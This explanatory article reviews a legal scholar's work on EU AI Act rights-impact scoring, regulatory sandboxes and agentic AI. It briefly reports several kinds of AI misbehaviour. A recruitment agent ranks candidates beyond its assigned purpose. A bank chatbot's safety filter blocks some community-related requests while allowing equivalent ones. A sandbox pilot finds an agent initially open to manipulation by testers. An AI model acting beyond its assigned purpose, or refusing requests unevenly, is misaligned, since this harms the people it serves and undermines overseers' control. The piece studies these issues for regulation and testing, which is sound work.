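The chapter also mentions a detailed plan to reduce harm, agreed before use, and a six-week period for equality bodies and consumer agencies to comment, but neither is in Article 27 as adopted in 2024. The Act's preamble only suggests involving affected groups and independent experts. Public authorities have to register a summary of the assessment's findings, not publish the whole assessment as the chapter implies.

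These duties do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the July 2026 amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first is for the listed uses, and therefore for Article 27, and the second is for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

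### Ranking rights by scenario

The chapter's main contribution is a way to reason about conflicting rights. It relies on definitional balancing, in which a court settles a conflict by stating a rule that also covers future cases. Suppose a hospital wants to train a diagnostic program on patient records without the patients' consent. A judge using definitional balancing might rule that hospitals may do this during a declared epidemic if they remove the names and no other data would do. Later courts and software developers can apply that rule, though a new exception can still defeat it. A judge balancing case by case would decide only whether this hospital may use the records.

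An assessor starts by listing deployment scenarios, each described by a set of features. For each scenario, the assessor identifies the relevant legal duties and rights, then records which rights the scenario promotes and which it demotes. In one of the chapter's examples, a university uses AI to award scholarships:

- If students consent and the system stores little data, the scenario promotes privacy, non-discrimination and dignity.
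- If the system works without consent and considers only income, it promotes social assistance but demotes privacy.
- If it works without consent and considers only academic record, it promotes merit but demotes privacy.

Where rights conflict, the assessor ranks them with the operator ⊗, which Rotolo and Governatori first used for duties that arise from a breach. "Privacy ⊗ public health" means that privacy has priority unless the scenario demotes it, in which case public health has priority. The rules select the highest-ranked right that the scenario does not demote, and can also select lower-ranked rights that do not conflict with it.

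For general-purpose AI, the assessor first divides the possible uses into families. A language model that writes legal texts might help with judicial decisions or with drafting legislation, and each of these families has its own scenarios. The method then works the same way, but someone has to list the scenarios, which is hardest for models that other companies can build into their own products.

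### The score and the pandemic example

To compare scenarios, Ferrigno and colleagues give each right a weight of *y*/*x*, where *x* is its rank and *y* is the length of the list. A scenario gains that weight for each right chosen and loses it for each right demoted. The score in the 2023 compliance paper added points for values that a context promoted. In the newer version, a scenario can gain points for a right merely because nothing demotes it.

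In the chapter's pandemic example, a developer needs to train an AI system quickly and uses clinical data without the patients' consent. This demotes privacy and promotes public health. The list "privacy ⊗ public health" ranks privacy first, so privacy is worth 2/1 = 2 and public health 2/2 = 1. Waiting for consent would instead protect privacy but demote public health, because the system would arrive too late.

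| Scenario | Right chosen | Right demoted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use data without consent | Public health (1) | Privacy (2) | 1 − 2 = −1 |
| Wait for consent | Privacy (2) | Public health (1) | 2 − 1 = 1 |

The chapter defines minimal legal risk as designing the system for the set of scenarios with the highest total score. Waiting for consent scores 1 on its own, and including both scenarios would lower the total to 0. The developer should therefore drop the scenario without consent. Public health prevails in that scenario under the reasoning rules, but the score determines whether to design for it at all.

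Waiting for consent during a lethal pandemic scores better because the example ranks data protection above public health. That result may seem wrong, and putting public health first would swap the two scores. Elsewhere, the chapter suggests that health should outrank data protection when lives are at risk, which reverses the order in its pandemic example. The formula cannot determine which order is right, so this has to be decided in the balancing that precedes it.

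The length of the list also affects the result. Suppose the assessor adds education and freedom of movement below public health, and neither conflicts with it. Privacy is now worth 4, public health 2, education 1.33 and freedom of movement 1, so going ahead without consent scores 2 + 1.33 + 1 − 4 = 0.33. The developer should now keep this scenario, because any scenario with a positive score raises the total.

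The score also leaves out likelihood and severity, the two central quantities in the 2024 model. Leaking one patient's age and leaking a million psychiatric records would both demote privacy and lower the score by the same number of points. The chapter summarises the earlier model but does not connect it to the formula.

Example 5 of the preprint, which returns to the pandemic, also contains a slip. In one formal line, the scenario does not demote privacy, but the explanation below relies on it doing so. Taken literally, that line would make the rules choose privacy instead of public health.

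The chapter leaves a complete formal system to future work. *Normative Risk Assessment in the AI Act* (Ferrigno, Billi and colleagues, 2025), a three-page paper that Rotolo co-wrote, introduces one called DLRisk. The system uses defeasible deontic logic to rank rights, identify the facts that demote them and detect conflicts, so that a user can see the reasons for each trade-off.

### Criticism from other researchers

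Some critics object to the Act's risk-based approach itself. Mantelero (2025) considers a mainly risk-based law weak because it does not put principles specific to AI at its centre, and calls for a more coherent framework to combine the Act's various assessments. Rotolo's work might help build such a framework, but it stays within the risk-based approach that Mantelero criticises.

In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (August 2026), Gasiola, Cen and Zufall cite the 2024 model twice as one of several attempts to formalise the balancing of rights and to rate the severity of harm, but they do not test or criticise it. They share its premise that people can compare different harms to rights on a scale even when they cannot price them, but several of their arguments raise problems for the model.

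They read the Act as putting severity first. It bans most live facial recognition by police in public places because the practice interferes so seriously with rights, whatever the probability of harm in a given case. The 2024 grid, by contrast, rates major harm as only a limited risk when the likelihood is below 20%.

Likelihood is ambiguous because it depends on what counts as the event. Suppose software that predicts reoffending causes one wrongful detention in every 1,000 hearings, and courts use it in 5,000 hearings a year. The likelihood of a wrongful detention is 0.1% in each hearing, but the likelihood of at least one over the year is more than 99%. If the harm counts as major, then under the grid the risk is limited when likelihood is measured per hearing and unacceptable when it is measured per year.

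A company that assesses its own system has a reason to prefer the lower figure. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". A company could also collect little data, observe no harm and report a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several definitions of probability. The danger is greatest when companies use the 2024 model to argue that their own systems pose no significant risk, which is the use its authors consider more practicable.

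Companies may also lack the knowledge to assess themselves well. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. Frassinelli (2025) lists FRA's recommendations, which include backing self-assessment with independent oversight by bodies that have enough money and expertise in fundamental rights.

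## Regulatory sandboxes, AI agents and Rotolo's public views on AI

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests an AI system under the guidance of a public authority before the system reaches the market. The idea comes from financial regulation, and Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act extend it to AI. Rotolo has worked on these sandboxes as coordinator of EUSAiR. He has also co-written research on their design and, with Federico Galli and Giuseppe Contissa, a 2026 Italian legal commentary on the two articles.

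### How a sandbox works under the AI Act

Every EU member state must set up at least one national sandbox or join one that covers its territory. Regions and cities may add their own. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which also delayed the high-risk duties, moved it to 2 August 2027. Only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). Germany had simulated one with two medical AI systems. The final report dates from March 2026, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a web page by the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

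A company that enters a sandbox first agrees on a plan with the authority, covering what it wants to learn, how it will test the system and for how long. The authority then explains which duties apply and checks the steps the company is taking to limit risk. It can suspend or end the tests if they create a serious risk that cannot be reduced. Afterwards the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that its product complies. Small companies have priority and normally take part for free.

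A company that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines under the Act for breaches during the tests, but it remains liable for any harm it causes to others. Article 58 leaves many details, including who may enter, to further rules from the European Commission.

### EUSAiR and Rotolo's case for sandboxes

EUSAiR is a project that the EU funds through its Digital Europe programme. Its planned dates are 1 December 2024 to 30 November 2026, according to the *EUSAiR* page of CINECA, an Italian computing centre in the consortium.

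Published counts of EUSAiR's members differ. The project's *Consortium* page lists nine partners and three affiliated parties, while the LUMI supercomputing centre's *EUSAiR Project* lists 13 partners in seven countries. The missing member is LOBA, a communications organisation that Unibo Magazine lists but the project's own page does not. The others include four universities, supercomputing centres in Italy, Spain and Finland, Italy's cybersecurity agency and an association of small digital companies. Accounts also differ on whether the project is led by the University of Bologna or ICSC, Italy's national supercomputing centre. Rotolo belongs to both. According to the project's page, ICSC manages the project with Bologna's support.

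ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, was in charge of common guidelines on the law and governance of sandboxes. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center was to turn these into operating standards and benchmarks, and Bologna led the training. EUSAiR's *Project Overview* describes a planned kit for training the trainers of national officials, and sets a target that half of the innovators who benefit be small companies and start-ups.

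Rotolo emphasises small companies when he argues publicly for sandboxes. He told Unibo Magazine that sandboxes were "a crucial step towards harmonising the implementation of the AI Act". He said EUSAiR would work with the Commission's AI Office and all 27 member states to widen access, cut compliance costs and lower barriers to the market. ALLAI's press release *EUSAiR* reports that he said nearly the same thing at the end of the kick-off meeting in Bologna in January 2025. Small companies have the most to gain from harmonisation, since few can afford separate legal advice for each country where they want to sell.

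### What the pilots found

The project scheduled its pilots for October 2025 to April 2026. The European Commission's *AI Regulatory Sandboxes* notice invited applications from national authorities, research institutions and AI providers of any size. Applicants described their system and the legal questions it raised, then discussed them with the team in a one-hour meeting. They could ask for advice or for tests in a digital sandbox. One pilot involved AI-supported remote rehabilitation. The project behind it, VIPPSTAR (2026), presented it at a EUSAiR workshop in Brussels in April 2026.

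Another pilot involved Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent asks users questions from a checklist and writes a report on data protection risks. *MARLA*, a paper Rotolo co-wrote (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026), describes the pilot in five stages: map, assess, report, learn and adapt.

| Stage | What it involves | In the Covenance pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Turning legal duties into tests | The agent was not high-risk, so mainly transparency duties applied; Covenance also asked for tests of accuracy and robustness |
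| Assess | Running the tests | Testers compared an American and a European language model in three languages, and tried to manipulate the agent |
| Report | Presenting the results | Testers gave results with and without the agent's safeguards |
| Learn | Drawing lessons | Performance differed significantly between languages, and the agent was initially open to manipulation |
| Adapt | Changing the product, guidance or law | Covenance added safeguards and undertook to test every language it uses |

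The tests used open-source software that assembles a separate test environment for each company. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (2026), a paper by Buscemi and four co-authors about the software, reports an observable improvement in a system assessed in an early EUSAiR pilot.

Covenance found weaknesses before wider release, which is the purpose of a sandbox. The pilot gives less support to Rotolo's argument about costs. Taking part was free, but Covenance had to pay for all the computing the language models used, which limited how many tests the testers could run. EUSAiR intended to raise this problem with the AI Office. The team also had no data protection specialist, so the testers had to assume which answers were correct. The results were too weak to justify switching to the European model.

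EUSAiR's own lawyers played the national authority, so the pilot couldn't show how a real regulator would behave or how much companies value protection from fines. Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that their cases do not show that using MARLA improved the outcome. Showing that would take a controlled comparison.

Their other completed case, outside EUSAiR, concerns a customer chatbot at Banque Internationale à Luxembourg. The researchers and bank staff expanded a list of sensitive categories, such as country of origin, from seven to eleven. Staff then drafted more than 100 challenges for thousands of test runs in English, French and German. The chatbot showed no overt discrimination, but its safety filter blocked some requests connected with certain communities while it allowed equivalent requests connected with others. The bank decided to adjust the chatbot. The Act requires formal reports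 only for more serious matters, so the bank had no duty to report the problem, and another bank could easily repeat the mistake. Sandbox exit reports could spread such lessons, but authorities can publish the reports only if the company agrees.

### The argument of *Getting Regulatory Sandboxes Right*

Strict rules may stifle a new technology if they come too early, and harm may spread if they come too late. *Getting Regulatory Sandboxes Right* (2026), which Rotolo co-wrote with Novelli, Hacker, Floridi and two others, presents sandboxes as a practical way out of this dilemma, because authorities can gather evidence under controlled conditions and adjust the rules as they learn. EUSAiR supported the work.

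The article's main claim is that the AI Act puts learning about regulation ahead of technological disruption. Britain's financial regulator, by contrast, admits only "genuine innovation" to its sandbox. That would exclude much useful AI, such as a program that improves a shop's demand forecasts by 15% without changing how retail works. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues expect the AI Act's sandboxes to admit such a program if it raises a difficult question about compliance. An established foreign product could qualify on the same basis if its owner was unsure how to enter the EU market.

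They also interpret public interest broadly, saying it could cover not just health or environmental projects but also commercial products that serve EU strategy, such as European language models or alternatives to American cloud services. They accept that this criterion is subjective. But if competitiveness counts as a public benefit, most European AI companies could claim to meet the criterion, and it would hardly help an authority choose between applicants.

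Their recommendations cover three phases of a sandbox. Before testing, authorities should set entry criteria suited to the project and agree which agencies will take part. During testing, they should keep conditions realistic and review the system's risk category as it changes. Afterwards, companies need clear exit criteria and help with the move to the market. The European Parliamentary Research Service uses this three-phase account to discuss sandbox design in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a briefing on the difficulties of setting sandboxes up.

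The authors define a sandbox as a regime that often relaxes some rules, and find two main relaxations in the Act. A company can test a high-risk system on consenting users without meeting every duty that applies on the market. Under Article 59, it can also reuse personal data to develop certain systems in the public interest. For example, a start-up could use health records collected for other purposes to train a program for doctors. The personal data must stay in the sandbox, but the authors argue that the trained model can leave, because otherwise the exception would have little point.

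Sandboxes give companies less freedom to test on real users than it may seem, because such tests must meet the same requirements as real-world tests outside a sandbox. Genicot and Moraes conclude in *Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (2026) that sandboxes focus on legal guidance, while the separate procedure for real-world testing aims to remove legal barriers. Ahern doubts in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) that companies will find sandboxes attractive, because authorities cannot relax legal rules and completing a sandbox creates no presumption that the product complies. Companies may also worry about confidentiality. On this view, the main attractions are advice, the exit report, protection from fines and, for some projects, access to data.

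### Objections to sandboxes

In May 2026 Rotolo took part in a workshop on sandboxes at the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference in Brussels. Longo, Bagni and Seferi organised it with Andrea Simoncini. The three had discussed the policy challenges in *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes ecosystem* (2025). The resulting policy note from the workshop, CybeRights Center's *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), combines contributions from participants and other experts. It does not attribute opinions to individuals, so none can be treated as Rotolo's. EUSAiR supported the initiative, but much of the note is critical.

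One worry is that sandboxes will weaken protection. If a company reports that a duty is expensive or difficult, a government may take this as a reason to lower the standard. The contributors disagree, because the difficulty may call for clearer guidance or shared technical facilities instead. They also want authorities to record why synthetic or pseudonymised data would not suffice whenever they allow personal data to be reused. One contributor would bar anyone from using failed cases to argue for lighter rules. That seems too strict, since sandboxes are meant to improve regulation and some failures will show that a rule is badly designed.

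Another concern is that countries may run their sandboxes differently. A system that assesses creditworthiness may involve the sandbox authority, the banking regulator and the data protection authority, and each country may divide the work differently. Some workshop participants feared that companies would seek out the most favourable sandbox, and wanted a single AI office in each country. Other contributors preferred one lead authority that brings in specialists when needed. EUSAiR developed a framework for dividing these responsibilities but ran no pilot involving several sectoral authorities, so the harmonisation Rotolo hopes for remains largely untested.

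There is also little evidence that sandboxes help. The CybeRights Center note mentions a lack of robust economic analysis of what participants gain, even though the EU has introduced sandboxes in many areas of law. Buscemi and colleagues cite Allen's 2025 review of ten years of financial sandboxes, which found limited evidence that benefits to individual companies had improved regulation more widely.

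Finally, the tests may harm people who never agreed to take part. The Act leaves the company liable, but one contributor argues that victims should also have a clear way to hold the state responsible.

### AI agents

The AI Act classifies many systems by their intended purpose, which is harder to do with AI agents because they can divide a goal into steps, use other software and change their plans. For example, a company might use an agent to arrange job interviews. If the agent begins ranking the candidates to decide whom to invite first, it is taking part in recruitment decisions, a high-risk use, although nobody gave it that purpose.

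Rotolo made a similar criticism in *Agentic AI: An EU AI Act Paradigm Shift?*, a 2025 paper with Yasaman Yousefi and Marco Billi. As Buscemi and colleagues summarise it, the paper also identifies a gap in Article 14, which requires human oversight. Oversight of a highly autonomous agent may mean little unless a person has a technically guaranteed way to pause it, redirect it or shut it down.

In 2026 Rotolo and colleagues published two papers on how to tell agents apart, both with Imane Hmiddou as first author. *A Functional Taxonomy for Agentic AI* treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree, which depends on six characteristics:

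- the system's intended purpose
- the scenario in which someone deploys it
- its ability to learn
- its detachment from human supervision
- how it manages tasks
- its level of interaction

Covenance's agent works through a fixed checklist, so it has little freedom in how it does its task. An agent that chose its own questions, searched company files for the answers and passed work to other agents would be more agentic, even if it produced the same report. The taxonomy helps explain why the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, may need different tests for the two agents.

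*Risk Management for Agentic AI* adds a qualitative threshold, which the group calls "augmented algorithmic agency". Learning, tool use and coordination with other agents multiply risk. For example, an agent that learns a wrong rule about refunds may give bad advice, but one that can also make payments may repeat the error in hundreds of accounts before anyone notices.

Buscemi and colleagues mention no trials on working systems in their summary of the two papers, and they leave open whether the threshold will be useful across sectors. Companies would need to know how to apply it to borderline cases, especially if crossing it led to stricter oversight.

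Rotolo worked with Governatori again on a third paper from 2026, *Computing Compliance Procedures of Agentic AI Systems in AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, which the University of Bologna lists as a ten-page conference paper written with Ferrigno, Billi, Yousefi and Hmiddou. Agentic AI poses a problem for their earlier flowchart-based approach to compliance, because an agent that plans its own steps can depart from any flowchart, even one reconstructed from logs. Buscemi and colleagues recommend keeping a record of an agent's goals, plans, use of tools and human interventions, but this would cover only the paths the agent had already taken, and the agent might still break a rule when it chose a different path.

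Rotolo has also written about AI topics other than compliance. *Human, All Too Human* (2025), a chapter he wrote alone, is a philosophical study of intellectual property rights in AI-based creativity. He and four co-authors, including Novelli and Floridi, published an article in 2026 on using digital twins to improve democratic deliberation.
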